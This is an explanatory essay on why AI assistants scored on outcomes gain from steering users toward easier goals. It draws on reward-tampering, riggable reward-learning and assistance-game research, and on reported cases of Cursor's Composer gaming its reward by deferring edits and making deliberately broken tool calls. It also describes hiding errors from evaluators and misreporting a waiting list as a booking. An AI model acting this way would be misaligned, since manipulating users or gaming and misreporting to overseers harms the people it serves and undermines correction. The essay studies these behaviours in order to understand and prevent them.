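# Incentives for AI assistants to reshape user goals when they are scored on outcomes

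## What an outcome score measures and whose goal it uses

An AI assistant is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user. Developers train assistants partly by reinforcement learning, in which the assistant attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Under outcome-based scoring, the score depends on whether the user's goal was achieved, or on a proxy such as a rating, rather than on whether the assistant followed the stated request. Developers also use this kind of score to compare finished assistants.

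An assistant can do well on an outcome score by serving the goals people bring to it, or by moving people toward goals that are easier to satisfy or measure. The second is called goal reshaping, or steering. Whether a scoring rule rewards steering, whether any system has learned to steer, and whether users' goals have changed are separate questions. A rule can reward steering even if no system has learned to do it, and a system can try to steer users without changing their goals.

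Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a trip for a particular weekend, when few seats and rooms are available. Another weekend would be easy to book, and the traveller ends up going then and comes home happy. Whether the assistant succeeded depends on how the score was set up.

### Why designers score outcomes

Grading an assistant on literal compliance makes for a poor assistant, even though it seems to avoid the problem. Someone who asks for "a flight on Friday" probably doesn't want one that lands after the last train has gone, and probably won't think to mention it. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that agents struggle with vague or underspecified requests. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a user who recognizes that an answer is incomplete may reword the request without pointing out that anything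 went wrong. The opening message is therefore weak evidence of what the user wanted, and later messages are weak evidence of whether they got it. This gives a designer who cares about the trip good reason to score how it turns out.

Designers could instead grade each step the assistant takes. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares the two approaches and warns in passing that an agent optimized for total user satisfaction may influence users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Step-by-step grading also has drawbacks, which are discussed later with the other scoring rules.

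### Four choices inside the score

Anyone who builds an outcome score has to decide which goal to record, who records it, what counts as evidence of success, and when to measure the outcome.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, made all four choices explicit. In their test a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop, and the assistant under test handles the request with booking and database tools. Before any conversation starts, human annotators write the customer's instruction, including an identity, an intention and some preferences. They revise it until the company's rules leave only one correct final state of the database; for the retail tasks they ran more than 40 trials of each to catch ambiguities. The assistant never sees the instruction. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the annotated end state and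 looks for the required facts in the assistant's messages. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1, so a wrong booking or a missing fact brings the whole score to 0.

In this test, an assistant would earn nothing by steering the traveller. The annotator has written down the hard weekend as the goal, so an assistant that talks the simulated traveller into the easy one leaves the wrong booking in the database. More recent tests such as *T1-Bench* (2026) also give simulated customers predefined goals, even though T1-Bench's tasks include changing and cancelling bookings.

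A fixed record can be wrong or too narrow. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton's HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor test, in which a distressed customer wants to move a basic economy booking. The airline forbids changes to such tickets, and the recorded answer was to refuse. The model noticed that the rules allow cabin changes and that tickets in the higher cabin can be moved to other dates, so it proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the dates. The customer would have got the new dates, at extra cost, but the test marked this as a failure. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but the logic is easy to check against the rule it quotes.

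People also change their minds on their own. The prompt for the simulated user in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) allows the customer to "realize a different need" and marks this as rare. Any score tied to the opening goal would then penalize an assistant for helping with the new need.

Intercom, a company that sells customer-service software, made nearly the opposite choices for its AI agent, Fin. Its clients pay $0.99 for each "resolution". According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution occurs when the customer either confirms that the last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Nobody writes down a goal beforehand. Intercom judges success when the conversation stops, though it deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. A customer who leaves frustrated still counts as an "assumed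 resolution" unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. This is a pricing rule, and it affects the model only to the extent that Intercom tunes the model to produce resolutions. Used as a score, though, it would give the same credit for three travellers: the one who got the hard weekend, the one who came to accept the easy one, and the one who gave up and left.

### Raising the score without serving the goal

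There are at least four ways for an assistant to score well without meeting the traveller's original goal, and they depend on different choices in the set-up.

The assistant can change what the traveller wants by dwelling on the crowds and heat of the hard weekend until the traveller actually prefers the easy one. This raises the assistant's score whenever the score is based on the traveller's goal at the end of the conversation.

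An assistant can change what a traveller asks for without changing what they want. A traveller who wants a weekend that is hard to book may type "fine, book the other one" after the assistant has asked for the same dates a fourth time. A score that compares the booking with the latest request will record a success, and the transcript may not show that the traveller still wants the first weekend.

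The assistant can also leave the traveller's wish and request unchanged but mislead the traveller about what it achieved. It reports that it has booked the hard-to-get weekend when it has only secured a place on a waiting list. The traveller's rating will be high if it is collected that evening, but not if it is collected at the airport, where the traveller learns the truth.

Finally, the assistant can change the record of what the traveller wants. If it fills in the requirements field itself, it can enter "dates flexible", and a later check of the booking against that field will find no mismatch, even if the traveller's wishes have not changed.

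Technical papers on reward draw slightly different distinctions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function (the rule that assigns the number), from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. That process includes the human feedback, the observations that feed the calculation, the code, and the place in memory that holds the result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats influence on the human feedback that trains a reward function as one form of tampering with that function. It is debatable which category covers persuading a user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses "feedback gaming" for winning good ratings by manipulating the rater, and finds "tampering" more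 fitting for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes of preference or value. It also acknowledges that the mathematics would allow either description. A traveller who was briefly talked round therefore differs from one who now wants something else in how deep and lasting the change is, which a single rating will not show.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, give the common structure a formula. Their running example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback. Let $D_{t+1}$ be the true feedback after step $t$, the feedback the user would give on the basis of preferences they held before any manipulation. The assistant receives

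$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),$$

where $K_t$ is what the assistant asked about, $S_{t+1}$ is the state of the world, and $c$ is a corruption function. The user's mental state is part of $S_{t+1}$, and the assistant's actions affect it. An assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games, in their illustration, may produce preferences that are easier to predict, therefore easier to satisfy, and so end up with higher ratings.

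They also simulated the problem as a room in which an agent collects apples and reads its reward from the distance between two blocks. If the agent shoves one block, the reading is wrong until the next update puts that block back. If it shoves the other, which serves as the reference point, every later reading is wrong as well. In the traveller's case, the first shove corresponds to a rating given in a good mood after some flattery, and the second to a lasting change in what the traveller expects of a trip.

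### An incentive with no intention behind it

The basic worry is at least ten years old. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, wrote that an AI built to take instructions will, unless its designers prevent it, "forecast greater success in the eventualities where it receives easier user instructions". Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the founders of AI safety as a field, and he had much more powerful systems in mind than a booking assistant. The reasoning does not depend on the power. In a companion note last edited in March 2016, Yudkowsky, in *User maximization*, located the fault in the formula that the system maximizes. Write $g_0$ for the goal the traveller arrived with, and $g(p)$ for the goal the traveller ends up with when the assistant follows policy $p$, a policy being the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation. A designer can ask for the policy that maximizes

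$$P(g_0 \text{ is met} \mid p) \quad \text{or} \quad P(g(p) \text{ is met} \mid p).$$

The left-hand version treats the user's goal as a constant, while the right-hand version lets the policy affect it. A designer who uses the right-hand version is in effect telling the system to change the user's goal to one that is easier to meet.

This describes a system that works out the consequences of its options and picks the best. Training can produce the same behaviour without this reasoning. Suppose the booking assistant varies its wording at random, and in some conversations it mentions the easy weekend before it has finished searching the hard one. Some of those travellers switch. Their trips go through more often, so those conversations score higher, and training makes the wording more common, even though neither the assistant nor anyone at the company planned to change what travellers want.

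Something similar happened at Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function could not penalize code it had not written. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward; otherwise, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Selection by the reward would be enough to explain the behaviour, although the paper describes the model as "recognizing" that it would escape punishment. No user's goal changed, so this is not a case of steering, but it shows a scoring rule in live use producing a way of treating users that nobody designed. Asking before acting is also what a good assistant does when a request is vague.

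*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines incentives without reference to any state of mind. An incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the system's reward during training. A stricter definition is useful for comparing scoring rules. A rule has an influence incentive when every best-scoring policy changes the user's goals from what they would have been if the assistant had done nothing. The next section calculates whether particular rules meet this condition. Even when a rule does, a system may never act on the incentive, because it saw too little data, trained too briefly, lacks the capacity, or learned some other behaviour that scored well enough.

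### Which changes count as manipulation

Incentive is the first of four axes along which Carroll and colleagues sort notions of manipulation. The others are intent, covertness and harm.

They say that a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they use the idea to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. One way to look for intent is to check whether the behaviour adapts. For example, if mentioning crowds stopped working on travellers, would the assistant find something else that worked? There is no agreed way to measure this. But without intent in the definition, a system that produced a manipulative sentence once, while trying things at random, would count as a manipulator.

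Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this view, a traveller who knows that the assistant is arguing for the easy weekend has been persuaded if they agree and coerced if they do not. Manipulation can rely entirely on true statements, as when a person keeps someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

Harm is the most contested axis because it requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is the person as they were at the start, every change looks suspect, even though people change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues discuss using natural shifts instead, meaning how a user's preferences would have changed without the system, but this requires defining "without the system". Some researchers would avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. The objection is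 that this would include a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn faster, which is useful only because it changes what they believe.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. It offers no formal test for telling these apart, but one could draw on its discussion of "preference-change preferences", the preferences people have about how their preferences come to be. On an account the paper cites, subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable. The paper also discusses "sludge", friction that makes a course of action slower or more complicated than it needs to be. The assistant that keeps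 asking for the same dates creates sludge, and few travellers would endorse having their plans shaped that way.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it requires both. This gives a reason to think that a traveller steered onto the easy weekend has lost something even if they end up content, because somebody else helped set the goal they achieved. How much this matters depends on what the weekend was for, since in the paper's account lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. Another date may work just as well for a traveller who wanted a rest, but it is useless to one who wanted to attend a sister's wedding, however smoothly the booking goes.

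A changed goal is poor evidence of wrongdoing by itself, because the original goal may not have been attainable. Suppose the hard weekend has sold out, the assistant says so, and the traveller thinks it over and picks the other one. The assistant's message changed the traveller's goal and raised the odds of a good score, but it clearly helped the traveller, who could not have followed the old plan and chose the new one knowing why. The message counts as influence if the comparison is with an assistant that does nothing. If the comparison is instead with a traveller who searches for flights alone and finds none, the message may have changed only how long the discovery took.

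Now suppose that three suitable seats remain, and the assistant truthfully says that the weekend is filling up fast and that the airline cancelled several flights last month. This traveller also picks the easy weekend, gets it, and leaves a good rating. A score that compares the final booking with the final request is the same for both assistants.

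## Why easier goals raise the expected score

### A calculation with invented figures

In the traveller example, the assistant can book the hard weekend with probability 0.3 and the easy one with probability 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the argument does not depend on their exact size. Steering, here a few well-placed remarks about crowds, persuades half of all travellers to switch to the easy weekend. The other half keep their plan, and the assistant then does its best to book the hard weekend.

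If the score uses the goal that the traveller holds at the end, an assistant that never steers has an expected score of 0.30. One that steers has

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

The score doubles even though the assistant is no better at finding seats. If trips are scored against the goals travellers arrived with, the trips of those who switched score 0, and steering lowers the expected score to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

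Write $q$ for the chance that steering works and $c$ for its cost in points of score (some travellers will dislike the remarks and leave). When the score uses the final goal, steering pays if

$$q\,(p_{\text{easy}} - p_{\text{hard}}) > c.$$

When the score uses the original goal, steering changes the score by $-q\,p_{\text{hard}} - c$, which is never positive. If the only available policies are steering and leaving the traveller alone, an influence incentive exists exactly when the inequality holds. The inequality must be strict because, in a tie, leaving the traveller's goal unchanged is also a best-scoring policy.

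The condition depends on the gap between the two probabilities. An assistant that could book any weekend would gain nothing by steering the user, so making assistants more competent at hard tasks weakens the incentive to steer. But a more competent assistant is probably also more persuasive, which raises $q$. The formula does not determine which effect is larger.

Real graders seldom stick to either the original or the final request. Suppose a grader uses the final request in a share $w$ of conversations and the original request in the rest, and steering carries no penalty. Steering then raises the expected score whenever $w\,p_{\text{easy}} > p_{\text{hard}}$. With the figures above, this happens once the grader uses the final request in slightly more than a third of conversations.

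Scoring on the original goal can also fail to reward useful behavior. If the hard weekend has sold out, $p_{\text{hard}}$ is 0, and the assistant scores 0 whatever it does. The score then gives it no incentive for or against mentioning the other weekend, even though any decent travel agent would mention it.

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) prove a related result about firms that run prediction systems. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it can cause in its participants' data by choosing among the actions open to it. A firm that fits its model to past data only learns from behaviour, but one that picks its model by how people behave after release can also steer them toward behaviour that is easier to predict. The extra gain from picking models this way has an upper bound that depends on performative power, provided the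 firm's loss does not jump when the data change slightly. The chance $q$ plays a similar part in the booking example, since an assistant that cannot persuade anyone gains nothing by trying. In their model, personalization raises performative power, while competition and outside options lower it, just as a traveller with another booking app open is harder to persuade.

A moving target is not unusual for an assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that personalized assistants take the user's currently inferred preferences as their target. If the assistant's own messages helped produce those preferences, scoring it against them amounts to scoring on the final goal.

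### Goals that are easier to check

A score counts only the successes that the evaluator, whether a person or a program, detects. If success has probability $p$ and the evaluator detects a success with probability $d$, the expected score is $p\,d$.

Suppose the traveller wants a weekend that an elderly father will enjoy. The assistant can achieve this with probability 0.8, but the feedback form has no question about the father and records only half of the successes, so the expected score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The traveller could instead want a four-star hotel within a kilometre of the sea and under a set price. The assistant can achieve this with probability 0.7, and a program can verify every success, so the expected score is 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70. If the assistant moves half of such travellers from the first goal to the second, its expected score rises from 0.40 to 0.55. But the share of travellers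 who get what they want, even judged by their final goals, falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The incentive can therefore favour a goal that is harder to achieve if success is easier to detect.

This assumes that the score misses some successes but never counts a failure as a success. Intercom's rule can count failures as successes, because it usually treats a customer's leaving without complaint as a resolution. Let $f$ be the chance that a failure is counted as a success, so that the expected score becomes $p\,d + (1-p)f$. If the assistant meets a vague goal half the time, every success is detected and $f = 0.8$, the expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, which is higher than the checklist's. Under such a rule the assistant scores better by moving people toward goals that are hard to check, whereas a score that only misses successes favours checkable goals.

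*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses two failures of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which scores come from people's judgements. In one example, an agent runs commands on a computer and the evaluator sees only a log file. The agent can hide error messages from the log. If the evaluator thinks this is unlikely enough, training favours hiding errors, and the evaluator systematically overestimates how well the work went. The paper calls this deceptive inflation. In a variant, the evaluator is too sceptical of an uneventful log, so training favours verbose logging even though it makes the agent's policy worse. The paper calls this overjustification. The evaluator's goal stays the same in both examples, but they show that training depends on the part of an outcome the evaluator can see. An assistant that can influence goals has one more way to make its successes visible.

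Economists have studied this problem in human employees. In 1991, Holmstrom and Milgrom analyzed jobs with several tasks, only some of them measurable. In their example, a teacher paid according to test scores spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies their result to AI and concludes that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward if they cannot reward the other things that matter. The comparison understates the problem because a teacher can only shift effort among tasks the school has set, while an assistant that talks to its user can affect which task the user sets.

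### Learning a goal while pursuing it

In the calculations so far, the assistant has two options and a fixed chance of success. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) covers the general case, in which an agent starts without knowing its goal and learns it from experience while already acting on it.

Their agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The complete sequence is a history $h$. A reward function $R$ gives a number to every complete history and stands for one candidate goal. A reward-learning process $\rho$ is any rule that assigns probabilities $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to the candidate goals once the history is complete. This is a very broad definition, and it covers procedures that nobody would ordinarily call learning, such as writing one's own goal on a slip of paper and then reading it. The agent also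 has a prior $\xi$, its initial beliefs about which environment $\mu$ it is in. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

In this formula, the history determines both how well the agent did and which goal its performance is scored against. An agent can therefore raise $V$ by doing better at a goal or by producing a history that points to a goal that is easier to score well on. The same is true of Yudkowsky's right-hand formula, where the user's goal depends on the policy.

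Two properties of $\rho$ limit this. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on the environment, so that the agent's experience reveals the goal and does nothing to produce it. Formally, there must be some distribution $\eta$ over goals, given environments, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

The agent uses its history to work out which environment it is in, and reads the goal off from that.

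A process is *unriggable* if no policy can shift the goal on average. For each history, take the average of the candidate goals, weighted by their probabilities:

$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R.$$

The process is unriggable if, at every point in the interaction, the expected value of $e_\rho(h)$ is the same whichever policy is followed from then on. Otherwise, it is riggable.

A companion essay, *Learning and manipulating learning*, explains the idea with a coin tossed out of the agent's sight. Heads means one goal and tails another. If the agent doesn't look, it considers each goal equally likely. If it looks, it becomes certain of one goal, with even odds as to which. Either way, the average probability of each goal is one half, so the process is unriggable as long as the agent can only look. If the agent can also turn the coin over, it can choose its own goal.

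### The child, the mother and the father

In Armstrong and colleagues' running example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and will take the answer of whichever parent they ask as final. Banking is easier to do well at and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. The child's only action is to ask the mother or the father. The rule for learning the goal never changes, but the child's beliefs about what the parents will say determine what kind of learning process it is.

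| The child's beliefs | Ask the mother | Ask the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, banker or doctor with equal chances | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

An assistant that knows how a user will answer each question can choose the user's goal by choosing which question to ask. For example, it may know that "Are your dates flexible?" will get a yes and that "Which weekend did you have in mind?" will get a weekend that is hard to accommodate, though both questions are innocent. Similarly, a child who knows that their mother will say banker and their father will say doctor chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents agreed, there would be a fact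 about which career is right, and asking either of them would uncover it.

In the middle row, asking either parent gives even odds of each career, so the child cannot push the result one way on average. The process is still influenceable, because no underlying fact fixes the answer. If such a fact existed, there would be a single right goal in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother in that world becomes certain that banking is the goal, without knowing whether the father would have agreed, so banking must be the right goal. But a child who asks the father becomes just as certain of medicine, so medicine must be the right goal in the same world, which is a contradiction.

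A follow-up essay, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, points out that this middle case is also fragile, because it holds only while "mother banker, father doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and now puts the first combination at 0.4 and the reverse at 0.1, leaving the two cases of agreement at 0.25 each (figures invented here). Asking the mother now gives banker with probability 0.65 and an expected payoff of 6.85, against 4.15 for asking the father, so true information has made the process riggable. If the parents had settled on one answer beforehand, the diary would have changed the child's expectations of both parents' answers equally.

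An assistant might have a record of its past conversations with a user. The record helps it understand the user, and may also show which phrasings get which answers.

### Manipulation without any shift on average

An unriggable process can still reward manipulation, as a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. A coin flip determines whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a button that swaps the reward but not the side, so that an agent playing white gets a point when black wins. The process is unriggable because "white wins" is the rewarded result half the time, whether or not the agent presses the button. But the agent still scores better by pressing it, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

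A process can keep the average goal constant while the agent changes which goal goes with which situation. Suppose travellers come from two cities, and half of them want the early weekend and half the late one. Seats from one city are available only early, and seats from the other only late. An assistant that talks each traveller into the weekend with seats may leave the overall split at half and half. A company that monitored the share of travellers asking for each weekend would then see no change. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guessed at a similar statistical interpretation, in which uninfluenceability resembles a requirement of no effect on any individual case, while the weaker property concerns only the average effect.

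The main theorem of the *Pitfalls* paper shows that being unriggable and being uninfluenceable are nearly equivalent. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same probabilities for all observations and the same average goal after every history. Because the average goals match, the two processes also have the same best policies.

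In the uninfluenceable counterpart, the true goal for the child in the middle row is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ in the world where both parents say banker, where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banking and medical reward functions. Where the parents disagree, it is an even mixture of the two. These goals give the correct averages, but it is hard to interpret "one and a half times banking minus half of medicine" as a fact about what the child should want. The construction may also need environments that could not occur. In the chess game, it has to allow for a coin that would have landed differently had the agent pressed the button. The agent still presses the button in the uninfluenceable version, because the best policies are the same in both versions.

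An "uninfluenceable" learning process does not guarantee good behaviour. A reader's comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent whose goal is fixed in advance as "the human teacher smiles as much as possible". The agent's actions cannot affect which goal it has, so the process is uninfluenceable, yet the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Similarly, an assistant with the fixed goal of a high user rating cannot rig its goal, but it can still gain by changing what the user wants, because the user's wishes are now part of the world that the goal scores. The definitions protect users only if the system is learning about the user's goal itself.

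### Accepting a loss under every candidate goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to make choices that are bad under every goal it might end up with. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Suppose asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whichever goal applies. Asking her is then worse for a future banker (9 instead of 10) and for a future doctor (0 instead of 1). The best-scoring policy still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1.

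Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it, and that for every riggable process, the candidate goals can be relabelled so that the best policy does. Relabelling here means substituting goals in a way that keeps the structure of the process and preserves weighted averages. So no feature of a riggable learning process itself rules the sacrifice out, though not every rigging agent makes it with the goals it actually has.

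In the travel case, suppose the assistant spends twenty minutes persuading travellers to switch to the easy weekend while fares for both weekends go up. Whether or not they switch, travellers pay more than they would have paid for the same weekend at the start. The assistant's score still rises if enough of them switch.

### The gridworld and the counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues also ran the career example as a small simulation. A robot moves on a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of its starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money, worth 10 if the goal is banking, is one square north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 if the goal is medicine, is one square south. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The robot learns its goal from the first parent it reaches, and if it reaches neither, it counts each goal at half weight. The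 team trained it by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

They compared this standard robot with one that used a repaired learning process. The repair replaces the goal that the robot's own behaviour produces with the goal that some fixed default policy would have produced. Their illustration is an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but doing so tells it nothing about its goal. For a default policy $\pi$, the repaired goal distribution in environment $\mu$ is

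$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

In the grid, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the correct goal became whatever she would say. The robot did not have to visit her if it already knew her answer.

| What the robot believes | Standard robot, by its own score | Standard robot, by the mother's answer | Repaired robot |
|---|---|---|---|
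| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard robot walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, then comes back for the money. Going straight north would be better under either goal.

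When both parents would say doctor, the standard robot never asks, because asking would commit it to medicine and a reward of about 1. As long as it stays uncertain, it can collect the money and count half of the reward of 10. Judged by the mother's answer, it has achieved nothing and lost 0.1 for the move. An assistant would do the same if it assumed flexible dates until told otherwise and avoided asking. This would change the goal the assistant works from without changing the traveller's mind. In the third row, the robot asks the father because he is nearer, and follows the wrong parent whenever the two disagree.

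These results show only that the repair works as designed, because the repaired robot follows the mother's answer by construction and was scored against that same answer. Someone who thought the father knew better would interpret the table differently. With the traveller, the designer has to make a substantive choice of default policy. The designer could ask what the traveller would have requested if the assistant had only listened, which preserves the original plan even if it is for a weekend that has sold out. Or the designer could ask what the traveller would have requested after a neutral report of what is available, which allows one useful kind of influence and excludes the remarks about crowds. The formula works with either default, but it also requires a good prediction of conversations that never took place.

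Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of unriggable processes. A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That is a poor fit for users whose goals change during the work, a problem that has its own literature.

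### Assistants that developers train first and deploy afterwards

The formal model assumes that the agent knows how its history will determine its goal, including the relevant probabilities, and uses this knowledge to choose its policy. It also assumes that the agent learns its goal and pursues it within a single lifetime. Armstrong and colleagues note that learning a goal and pursuing it are typically separate processes at different stages. For example, a developer may collect ratings, fit a reward model to them, train the assistant against that model, and release the assistant with its parameters frozen.

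If the ratings come from a fixed set of old conversations, the assistant cannot change anyone's goal during training, though the ratings may still favour steering if earlier assistants persuaded travellers to change their goals and were rated well for it. If training includes live or simulated users and the score depends on their final goal, the assistant's behaviour during training can affect both the goal and how well it is met. The deployed assistant can then keep the habits it learned in training without learning anything more.

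The assumption about knowledge matters less than it first appears. The gridworld robot's program included the rule for updating its goal, but the robot found its policies by trial and error and didn't need to reason about why avoiding the parents raised its score. Selection by score can likewise lead an assistant to reshape users' goals without such reasoning, as in the earlier example of the easy weekend mentioned too soon.

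Some developers also keep training their models after deployment. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor can ship a retrained version of Composer as often as every five hours. Each version is trained on data produced by the previous one's behaviour, which is much closer to the single life of the formal model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained on fixed data from user conversations, but it argues that continually updating a model on its own conversations would bring major gains.

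Cursor's training loop has already produced behavior similar to that of the robot that never asks. The team originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data. The team fixed this by counting the broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, and that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. This argument is reasonable for tricks of this kind, but it assumes that what users want stays fixed. A model that changed what users want could raise the reward without being better by their original standard. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that this has happened.

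Even a developer that trains only on old data usually tests new versions on live users and keeps the one with the better figures. Hardt and colleagues class such tests with the methods that can steer users, since the figures include each version's effect on them. Cursor's own test of Composer 1.5 found 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Better code would produce that result, but so would users coming to expect less, and the figure alone doesn't show the cause.

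Within a conversation, a frozen assistant does learn its goal while acting on it, because it infers what the traveller wants from replies that its own messages shape. *rigging is a form of wireheading* discusses a bot that asks users for a secret password and earns reward when they enter it correctly. While the bot can send only one standard request, the replies show who knows the password. Once it can send any message, as a language-model assistant can from the start, it can give users the password before asking for it.

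## What assistance games rule out and what they leave open

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine share one payoff, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to define formally what it means for a machine to serve someone's values. The goal in their game never changes, so the machine cannot raise the payoff by replacing the goal with an easier one.

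### One payoff and a hidden goal

The game begins with a random draw of two things: the state of the world, $s$, and a parameter $\theta$, which stands for the person's goal. The person sees $\theta$. The machine knows only how likely each value was, and this gives it its first belief. At each step, both players see the current state and choose actions, $a^H$ for the person and $a^R$ for the machine. Each then sees what the other did, which lets the machine update its belief about $\theta$. Both receive the same reward, the world moves to its next state, and the process repeats. The best pair of policies maximizes

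$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The state and the actions carry a time index, but $\theta$ does not.

The machine serves the person's goal without taking on the person's tastes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

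Sharing a payoff also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In another of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes the person is working as if alone will conclude that paperclips are probably worth a good deal more than staples and make 90 of them, for a joint total of 47.84. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a sign of near-indifference, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The person's own two items are worth 0.04 less this way, but the joint total is 3.16 higher.

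### Why changing the person's mind earns nothing

Suppose that under $\theta$ the traveller wants the hard weekend because a sister is getting married. The assistant dwells on the crowds, and the traveller then asks for the easy weekend. Booking it gives the assistant no reward, because the reward still depends on the $\theta$ drawn at the start. The learning process is uninfluenceable in the previous section's sense, because the assistant's actions can reveal $\theta$ but cannot alter it.

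The standard assistance game gives the assistant no incentive to change the user's goals, but this follows from how the model is built, not from a finding about persuasion. The game has no variable for a later wish. If a traveller types "book the other one", the model can treat the message as evidence about the user's fixed goals, $\theta$, or as a mistake, but not as a change of mind. If a designer adds a variable for the user's current wish, the protection remains only if the payoff ignores that variable.

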